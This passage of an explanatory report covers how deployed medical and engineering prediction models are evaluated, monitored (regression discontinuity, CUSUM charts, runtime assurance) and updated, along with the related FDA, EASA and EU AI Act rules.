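Silent comparison is more informative when an independent test can establish the truth regardless of what the software recommends. CathEF, one of the models Kadoury and colleagues describe, uses X-ray video to estimate how well the heart pumps. They evaluated it on 207 patients at two hospitals, starting in silent mode, and compared its estimates with ultrasound examinations done within seven days. Its AUC for detecting weakened pumping was 0.84. This comparison works because ultrasound measures the patient's present condition, whereas no examination can measure how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

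### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

When patients receive a treatment only if their score reaches a threshold, *regression discontinuity* estimates the treatment's effect by comparing patients just above and just below that threshold. The analyst fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, then measures the jump between the lines at the threshold. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* (2014) gives the example of prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients with a risk score above 20%. The jump in cholesterol at 20% is the average effect for patients at that score. It applies to patients with other scores only if the effect is the same for everyone.

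*A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) calls the design "sharp" if everyone follows the rule and "fuzzy" if some don't. In a fuzzy design, the analyst divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in the share of patients treated. If the event rate drops by 10 points at the threshold while the share treated rises from 10% to 90%, the estimated effect is a drop of 10/0.8, or 12.5 points. This estimate applies to patients whose treatment depends on which side of the threshold they fall on.

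The analyst must know which threshold was actually applied. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) discusses a blood test for clots, after which doctors may order a scan of the lung arteries. Guidance typically recommended the scan above 500 nanograms per millilitre, but some hospitals used 460 or 470. A patient with a result of 480 might therefore get a scan in one hospital and not in another.

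Doctors must also be unable to move patients across the threshold. If a worried doctor repeats a blood pressure reading until the score passes 30%, the patients just above the threshold will be sicker in ways the records do not show. An unusually large number of patients just above the threshold is a warning sign.

Locking a policy makes this method easier to use. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) notes that existing designs assume a fixed model and threshold, and develops a method for systems where either changes. A threshold based on staff capacity is particularly suitable because it need not correspond to any medical difference between the patients on either side. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* describes a readmission score at Duke University's hospitals. Staff estimated they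 could help 25% of discharged patients, so they set the threshold to flag the top 25%. The software required a fixed threshold, which they had to keep checking because the mix of patients could change.

Measuring a score repeatedly can also bias the comparison. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines hospital alerts that go out when a patient's vital signs cross a threshold. An analyst might classify patients by their highest score during the stay, but treatment can change later scores. If the threshold is 7, a patient who scores 6 and then deteriorates to 7 leaves the group just below the threshold. Only patients who did not deteriorate remain in that group, so the untreated patients look healthier than they should. Using each patient's first score avoids this, but some patients will cross the threshold later, which makes the design fuzzy.

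### Why a year of data may not be enough

Suppose hygiene has improved and the infection has become partly resistant. Among patients near the hospital's threshold, 20% now have an event without treatment and 15% with it. In a year, the hospital has 200 such patients just below the threshold and 200 just above. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.038,

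or 3.8 percentage points. If the hospital observes a difference of exactly 5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12. The treatment might be slightly harmful or very effective. Only about one year in four would produce a statistically significant result.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

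N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

Here α₀ and α₁ are the event rates in the two groups, and 3.841 corresponds to a 5% significance level. For rates of 20% and 15%, N is 444. But with 444 patients in each group, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would detect it about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the hospital needs about 900 patients in each group, which takes four and a half years, and the drug's effect could change again in that time.

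Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *region of indistinguishability* for the combinations of event rates that are too close to tell apart reliably with a given number of cases. With 200 patients in each group and a rate of 20% in one, their formula puts any rate from about 13% to 28% in the other group within this region.

A threshold comparison needs even more patients, because those above the threshold were already at higher risk. If their untreated risk is 3 points higher, a simple comparison would show a benefit of 2 points instead of 5. Fitting a line on each side of the threshold corrects for this, but if the scores are evenly spread, it doubles the standard error to 7.6 points. The hospital would then need four times as many patients, or 18 years of data.

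### Small probing signals in physical systems

Engineers can sometimes experiment more gently, because many physical systems recover from small disturbances. In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of *dual control*, in which a controller has to keep a system on target and also test how it behaves, though these aims can conflict.

In the tank example, a year of readings at a 50% opening fits both a healthy valve and a worn one that leaks. To tell which, engineers can suspend the automatic adjustment for five minutes and open the valve by another 4 percentage points. A healthy valve adds 20 litres in that time, and the worn one adds 10. Setting the valve 4 points below normal for the next five minutes brings the level back. The engineers can choose these valve movements beforehand, so the test does not need to be random.

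If each reading of the tank's volume is typically off by 10 litres, the change between two readings has a standard error of about 14 litres, so a single probe cannot reliably distinguish a change of 20 litres from one of 10. Averaging 32 probes reduces the standard error to 2.5 litres, which is enough. A probe twice as large needs only 8 repetitions, but it moves the level twice as far.

The engineers can estimate the worst result in advance. If the valve stuck at 54%, the tank would gain 4 litres a minute, which an operator should have time to correct. The engineers should still probe only when the level is well away from its limits, and have the controller resume control as soon as the level leaves a set range.

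A small probe measures the response only near the present setting, so a valve that works at 54% may still stick at 80%. Emergency shutdown valves, which can stand open for years, present a similar problem. Operators can close one slightly to check that it moves, but this does not prove that it would close completely.

### Randomising where both options are acceptable

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test of whether predictions influence outcomes. A computer randomly assigns each case one of two predictions, and the analyst compares the outcomes of the two groups. In a hospital, this could mean showing doctors false risk scores, so it would be better to randomise between treatments that doctors already consider acceptable. Gower-Winter and Krempl warn that such tests can be unethical or too expensive. The simplest version of their test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone.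 If a treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, the average difference is zero.

The hospital's threshold is a good place to run a trial. Suppose 400 patients a year have predicted risks between 27% and 33%, and the 200 above 30% now receive the treatment. The hospital could instead assign the 200 treatments by lottery among all 400. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the analyst does not need to fit lines as in the threshold comparison, and the standard error is half as large. If the predictions are correct and the treatment halves the risk, the lottery leads to about 1.5 extra events a year, because some treatments go to patients with a slightly lower risk.

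Whether this is acceptable depends on why the threshold is at 30%. If doctors set it where benefits and side effects balance, neither option is clearly better for these patients. If the hospital has only enough of the drug for 2,000 people, drawing lots is arguably as fair as relying on a difference of a few points in an uncertain estimate. But if neither reason applies and everyone near the threshold would benefit, the hospital should treat them all.

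### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

Randomisation can also help a hospital check its predictions, though less than one might expect. In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues simulated their model of hospital readmissions, which predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The study compares three criteria for acceptable performance:

- *Average predictive values*: the positive and negative predictive values stay above set limits.
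- *Predictive values in subgroups*: the same holds within each of several groups that the team names in advance.
- *No over-confidence*: in no group are the predicted risks more extreme than the true ones by more than a tolerance, which was 2 points in the simulation.

The model is over-confident by 10 points if it predicts 80% when the true risk is 70%, or 20% when the true risk is 30%. The criterion does not count under-confidence, so predicting 60% for a patient whose true risk is 90% does not violate it.

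Each of the three criteria can use either observational data, where clinicians choose the option, or randomised data, so there are six procedures. The simulated clinicians followed the model closely. The randomisation also favoured the option the model recommended, but less strongly. If the model predicted that an appointment would lower a patient's risk by 50 points, the patient had a 95% chance of getting one in the observational data and a 73% chance in the randomised data.

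All six procedures are versions of the CUSUM chart. The charts for predictive values weight each outcome by the inverse probability of the option the patient received. In the example, a patient without an appointment has a weight of 21 in the observational data and less than 4 in the randomised data. The over-confidence chart does not need these weights because it compares each outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received.

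Feng and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 simulated patients and then locked it. After 500 more patients, the true risks suddenly changed. In the 12 settings, the change was either 10 or 20 points, affected patients either with or without appointments, and applied to all of them, a subgroup that the charts tracked, or one that they did not track exactly. The charts had a false-alarm limit of 10% over 4,000 patients. A seventh, naive chart used the raw predictive values, which clinicians' decisions distort, so its real false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than the limit.

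| Criterion | Data | Requirements | Detection speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | observational | positivity; no unrecorded reasons for treatment; a preliminary study of clinicians' habits | slower than the over-confidence charts |
| Average predictive values | randomised | positivity | faster than with observational data if the change affected patients with appointments; otherwise slower |
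| Subgroup predictive values | observational | as for the average, plus limits for each group | ahead of or behind the average, depending on how widespread the change was |
| Subgroup predictive values | randomised | positivity; limits for each group | same effect of randomisation as for the average |
| No over-confidence | observational | no unrecorded reasons for treatment | fastest of the adjusted charts, together with the next |
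| No over-confidence | randomised | no further assumptions | about the same as with observational data |
| Naive predictive values | observational | none made explicit | erratic: sometimes the fastest, sometimes among the slowest |

Randomisation slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments, because the observational data included more of these patients than the randomised data. The over-confidence charts tended to have the greatest advantage when the decline was small or affected few patients.

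The simulation may favour the over-confidence charts, though, because it moved every affected risk towards 50%, which made the model's predictions over-confident. A different kind of change could produce a different ranking.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the over-confidence chart with observational data is a reasonable choice for this model, since it needs no randomisation or preliminary study. But the model must be well calibrated at the start, and an alarm may concern only a very small group. The team also can't use the data to rule out unrecorded reasons for clinicians' decisions.

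In the hypothetical hospital, such a chart could check the predicted risk *with* treatment, but not whether the drug still helps.

### The conflict between safety and information

Safety rules often restrict the variation that provides the most information. A comparison of treated and untreated flagged patients is most precise if about half go untreated. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error is about 2 points, but the hospital should expect 200 extra events if the treatment still works. Withholding treatment from only 1% of the same 2,000 patients would lead to about 4 extra events, but the standard error would rise to 11 points.

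Safer experiments tend to have less statistical power. Feng and colleagues mention *encouragement designs*, which randomise a prompt but leave the treatment decision to the clinician. Suppose a reminder raises the share of flagged patients treated from 90% to 95%. Nobody loses access to treatment, but the expected event rate drops only from 22% to 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the hospital would need about 26,000 patients in each group, which would take about 26 years to collect.

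Other choices reduce the conflict. If doctors suspect resistance, a laboratory can test bacteria from infected patients, which puts nobody at extra risk. The hospital could also compare its current drug with another that doctors consider equally good, so that every patient is treated. A trial on patients whose predicted risk is near the threshold also limits the harm, but its result may not apply to patients with a predicted risk of 60%, for whom a wrong decision matters most.

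### Approval and stopping rules

Limited randomisation can be justified if experts are uncertain which option is better and there is no safer way to find out. The trial must also be large enough to produce a useful result, because otherwise it exposes people to an experiment for nothing. If a single wrong action could destroy an aircraft or a reactor, engineers should experiment in a simulator or on a test rig instead.

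Someone outside the team that built the policy should approve the experiment. In a hospital, that is a research ethics board's job, and patients should give their consent. Kadoury and colleagues report that ethics boards at the participating institutions approved the prospective evaluations of CathEF and a second heart model. In a plant, the engineers responsible for safety should approve the size and timing of each probe, and the operator on duty should be able to cancel it.

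The plan should state in advance the reasons for stopping the trial, such as reaching the planned number of patients, an unexpected serious harm, too many missing outcomes, or outside evidence that settles the question. Since an independent committee checks the results several times, a common rule is to stop early only if the difference would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. With 100 patients in each group, 36 events against 15 would be enough to stop, but 30 against 15 would not, although it would be significant in an ordinary test. The committee may choose a less strict limit for signs of harm.

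The software should stop drawing lots automatically when the trial ends.

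## Responding to an alarm and changing the component

When the hospital's outcome chart raises an alarm, staff have to make decisions before they know what has gone wrong, because five or six more patients a day will receive treatment under a policy that may no longer suit them. They will decide better if someone wrote down the procedure, and named the person responsible for each step, before the system went into use.

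### Checking the alarm

Many alarms are false. If the chart gives about one false alarm a year and real changes occur every two years on average, only about one alarm in three is real. But if an alarm is real and the event rate has risen to 30%, the hospital should expect an extra event about every two days, so about four would occur during a week of checking. The procedure should therefore set a time limit for the check, such as two days.

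The first step after an alarm is to check the data. A physician can read the files of the last 20 patients with a recorded event to see whether an update to the records system has begun to count follow-up visits as new infections. Engineers can run the fixed test cases through the software and recalculate the chart from the raw outcomes. People tend to look hardest for errors that would explain an alarm away. They should look just as hard for lost records, because a data feed that drops events makes a real decline look smaller than it is.

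When a fault can cause harm quickly, the system should respond before anyone checks whether the alarm is real. An autopilot, for example, should hand over control at once, and engineers can find out on the ground whether the alarm was false.

### Whether to continue, hand over or stop

The response depends on how large the decline is, how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible, and whether it is still growing. The team can let the component continue with limits, switch to a fallback, or stop the activity.

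Stopping a treatment after an alarm can be the most dangerous choice. Suppose the event rate among treated patients has reached 32%, and the hospital suspends the treatment for two weeks, which affects about 77 flagged patients. The pause leads to about 25 extra events if the rate rose because patients are sicker, and about 6 if the infection is partly resistant. It helps only if the treatment has become harmful, in which case it prevents about 5 events. Without evidence that the treatment is causing harm, the hospital should continue it while investigating.

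Operators can still limit the conditions in which the component is used. If the decline in performance is confined to patients over 85, clinicians can decide about those patients themselves and leave the rest to the software. In the tank example, operators can reduce the demand for water to a level that a worn valve can supply.

### A fallback that is ready for use

A *fallback* is a simpler, separately tested controller, or a person, that takes over when the main component can't be trusted. It must not depend on whatever has failed. If the tank's level sensor reads too high, a backup controller that uses the same sensor will get the same wrong reading.

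People who rarely do a task get worse at it, so a human fallback may be unprepared to take over when automation disconnects. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots' inputs then stalled the aircraft, which never recovered, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing factors.

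A hospital can lose this skill through staff turnover. If a fifth of the clinicians leave each year, about half of those working after three years have never selected patients for the treatment without the software. Clinicians may also lack the time, since the hospital sees about 27 patients a day and assessing them all at 15 minutes each would take almost seven hours. The hospital can keep clinicians in practice by having them record their own choice for some patients before they see the flag. This doesn't change any patient's treatment.

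### Runtime assurance

In fast physical systems, software has to make the handover. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple, verified one while recovery is still possible. In the design described by Lazarus and colleagues, who trained the drone's parachute switch, engineers define a *safety envelope*, the set of conditions in which the system may operate. The monitor predicts whether the system is about to leave it. The recovery controller must bring the system to a safe state, but it can be useless for the mission, as a parachute is.

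The monitor does not rely on how the main controller works, so engineers can use a controller that would be impractical to verify. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and the recovery controller, which must both be simple enough to check. Lazarus and colleagues therefore ruled out a neural network for the switch and used a weighted sum of a few quantities, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance of the nearest edge of the permitted airspace.

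The monitor must also switch early enough to cover every delay before the recovery controller takes effect. A car travelling at 20 metres a second on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs 51 metres to brake. Suppose its monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and waits for a second reading to confirm the first, and the brakes then take 0.3 seconds to respond. The total delay can reach 0.5 seconds, in which the car travels 10 metres. If the monitor is set to switch 51 metres from an obstacle, the car may have only 41 metres left when braking starts, and it would then hit the obstacle at almost 9 metres a second (32 kilometres an hour).

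A margin of 61 metres assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. A faulty controller might accelerate instead.

| Before the brakes take effect | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| no delay | 51 metres |
| 0.5 seconds at constant speed | 61 metres |
| 0.5 seconds of acceleration at 3 metres per second squared | 69 metres |
| 5 seconds at constant speed while a human takes over | 151 metres |

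Engineers should also add the largest likely error in the distance reading. The last row shows why a human is a poor fallback for a fast system, but a human can respond in time when the system is slow. For example, the tank loses 10 litres a minute with its valve at 40% effectiveness. If a technician needs an hour to arrive, the alarm has to sound while at least 600 litres remain above the minimum level.

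A wider margin causes more unnecessary handovers. The drone's reward function subtracts 1 for leaving the airspace and a smaller amount, α, for opening the parachute. If α is 0.1 and the drone is at the last moment when the parachute would keep it inside, opening it is worthwhile only if the drone would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of leaving. The choice of α therefore sets the balance between safety and completed missions.

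Deploying the parachute is irreversible. A recovery controller that can return control should do so only at a wider margin than the one at which it took over. Otherwise, the two controllers may alternate rapidly near the limit.

Runtime assurance works only for dangers that a monitor can measure as they develop. It could not protect the hospital's patients from drug resistance, because each decision looks normal when the software makes it.

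### Finding the cause

A CUSUM chart gives a first clue to the cause, because the last time its total was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. If the staff have kept a log of changes, such as a new laboratory analyser or a different supplier for the drug, they can check what changed around that date.

Coincidence in time is weak evidence of a cause, since several things often change together. The team should look for an observation that would tell the possible explanations apart. A laboratory test for resistance can provide one, as can running a reference blood sample through the analyser.

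Improvement after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair fixed a fault. A false alarm follows a run of bad luck, so the event rate will probably return to 20% whatever the team does, and a useless repair will seem to have worked. The team therefore needs evidence of the fault itself.

### Repairing, recalibrating or retraining

A repair restores the conditions the engineers built the component for. If they correct the analyser, the risk score stays the same and its old test results still apply, so a repair is preferable where possible.

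*Recalibration* adjusts the predicted risks but keeps their order. EuroSCORE predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, so roughly halving every patient's predicted odds would correct the average. A predicted risk of 20% would become about 11%. Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because the analyst estimates only one number.

*Retraining* fits the whole model again, which may be necessary if different characteristics now predict the risk. A refit that ignores treatment can classify patients as low-risk when they were in fact treated successfully under the old policy. A model that takes treatment as an input avoids this error, but it must still extrapolate from healthier people to estimate the risk flagged patients would face without treatment. Trial data would be better, as would records from before the policy, if conditions are still similar. The team should also leave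 out data from any period when the feed was faulty, or the model will learn the fault.

None of these measures helps if the drug has stopped working. The hospital then has to change the action rule and have separate evidence for the new treatment.

### Testing the new version

Before testing a new version, the team should write down what results would justify accepting it. The team must test on patients it did not use for training, and it should not use the same patients every time, because after several rounds it will have selected versions that happen to suit those patients.

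Besides learning and potential, Burgon and colleagues measure *retention*, which is how well a new version handles older data. They calculate it by averaging the new model's scores on all earlier test sets, giving each set 0.61 times the weight of the next newer one. If the scores are 0.80 on the newest of three earlier sets, 0.78 on the middle one and 0.60 on the oldest, retention is 0.76. The low score on the oldest set matters only if patients like those still come to the hospital.

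In one simulation, the population moved through three sources of X-ray images over four updates. The model scored highest at the second update, when its potential was lowest. That score therefore came more from easier test images than from a better model.

### Releasing it in stages

A new version can go first to one ward, then to the whole hospital. If an error in it doubles the event rate among treated patients from 20% to 40%, the chart needs about 44 outcomes to detect the change. The hospital should therefore expect about 9 extra events before the alarm, whether the outcomes come from one ward or from all of them.

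Staging helps when outcomes arrive late. If the hospital waits 30 days for each outcome, a full release exposes another 164 patients and causes 33 further events. Starting with a ward that has a tenth of the patients exposes 16 and causes about 3. Staging reduces the total from about 42 extra events to 12, but the alarm comes after about 110 days instead of 38.

Engineers should keep the previous version installed so they can restore it quickly. But if that version set off the first alarm, restoring it is only a temporary fix.

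### Resetting the reference

After a change, the chart needs a new definition of normal performance. If sicker patients explain a rise to 32% and the treatment still halves their risk, keeping the reference at 20% would produce constant alarms. But raising the reference to 32% before anyone has found the cause would only silence the alarms.

Small resets can add up. A team that starts at 20% and accepts a rise of two percentage points five times reaches 30% without ever approving a rise of ten points. The hospital can prevent this by keeping a second limit that only its doctors may change.

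### Planned changes to medical software in the United States

Binding US rules usually require a manufacturer to get a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan*, or PCCP, lets the manufacturer get specified future changes approved in advance. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now contains that authorisation.

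The FDA's non-binding guidance on these plans for AI software, finalized in December 2024, recommends that each plan describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If a company sold the hospital its software, a plan could cover the refit each January. It might require tests on 3,000 new patients and an average calibration error below 2 percentage points. If the new version failed, the old one would stay in use. The company could not switch to another drug under the plan, because the plan would not include that change.

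These rules cover only changes that a manufacturer makes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change after release triggers renewed verification, but performance can drift without a design change.

In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists monitoring feedback and handling complaints among the duties manufacturers already have after a sale. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. Such reports suit failures that somebody recognises. In the hypothetical hospital, infections were always common among flagged patients and only their rate is abnormal, so no single patient or doctor would have reason to complain about the software.

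### The FDA's request for comment in 2025

On 30 September 2025, the FDA issued a request for comment, which creates no duties, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. The questions included what should trigger a reassessment, according to *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The trade news site MedTech Dive reports more than 100 replies, with little agreement on who should do the work. The manufacturers' association said locked models may carry lower risk and may not need monitoring after release. But locking the software does not prevent changes in the hospital.

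Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought vendors should be responsible for it. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association proposes standards for vendors that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to inform users. It also asks the FDA not to apply such standards to decision-support tools that are not legally medical devices because clinicians can review each recommendation independently. The variant of the hypothetical software that only advises clinicians might therefore be exempt from the monitoring standards, although its records are especially hard to interpret.

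### The discussion paper of August 2026

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about software that generates content such as text or images. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device's release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That monitoring might include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for drift. The options for handling changes to a device range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation beforehand.

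Accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes sense only if somebody does the monitoring and can act on it. For the hospital, monitoring would reveal a rise to 30% after about 11 excess events, or more if outcomes arrive late. A regulator who makes this exchange accepts that kind of harm. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges but has been reluctant to make them.

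The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes in *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that other companies supply. Even if a manufacturer leaves its own software untouched, a supposedly fixed component can change when a supplier updates the model it uses. Contracts can require notice of updates, and running the same test cases every week could catch some unannounced ones.

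Mondaq's legal commentary *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not mention the agency's old distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. That distinction fits generative AI devices badly. The FDA's earlier background paper, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), notes that these devices can be designed to give different outputs for the same input. Devices designed this way would not meet the agency's definition of "locked" even if their parameters never changed.

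The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups of hospitals and doctors wanted the makers of the tools to be responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to sharp boundaries between risk categories because manufacturers might design products to fall just inside a category with lighter requirements (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It wants requirements, including those for monitoring, to rise gradually with risk. It also asks for examples of when silent running would provide enough evidence.

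The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects the guidance could take months or years. A Senate discussion draft, which ExecutiveGov describes in *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

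### Learning in flight

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. This guidance covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, leaving learning in operation for later. EASA also asks applicants to plan which data they will record in service, so that they can check whether the original safety assessment still holds. A manufacturer can retrain a model on these data, but the new version needs approval like any other design change.

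The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. It is a consultation document and creates no duties until the agency adopts it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, allows high-risk systems to keep learning in use. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as one if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the original assessment. This exception resembles the American change control plan. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen if the hospital's score learned from outcomes that its own recommendations had altered.

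The monitoring duty applies to both fixed and learning systems. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor its operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

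These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including many medical devices. Those devices are already subject to the surveillance duties in the EU's medical device regulation. Most of the Act does not apply directly to civil aviation, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

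### Who monitors, who pays and who may stop the system

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, but there is little public evidence of how often hospitals monitor the AI they use. ECRI, a non-profit that tests medical equipment, says hospitals report having no consistent way to tell whether their AI tools work as intended. This claim comes from a press release about a contract ECRI had just won (ECRI, 2026), so it is not independent evidence of how widespread the problem is. Under the contract, ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from a group of US hospitals and publish the results in an online tool. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon.

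The FDA is paying for that project, but nobody has settled who should pay for routine monitoring. The American Hospital Association warns that some rural hospitals lack the staff for it and suggests grants. If vendors pay, they will probably pass on some of the cost, and they have a reason to set their alarm thresholds high. If hospitals pay, each has to detect problems using data from only its own few patients. If 14 similar hospitals pooled their outcomes, they could detect in about a week a decline that would take one hospital 14 weeks, provided the decline affected them all. But pooling would make a problem at only one hospital harder to detect. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that the shift towards monitoring in Britain, the EU and the United States will benefit patients only if regulators enforce it and someone funds it.

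Who can stop a system depends on the setting. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot immediately. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, though manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. Recalls and regulators' investigations are too slow for responding to an alarm, so the hospital should name someone on every shift who may switch off the software's automatic orders without asking the vendor, and someone else who must approve switching them back on.
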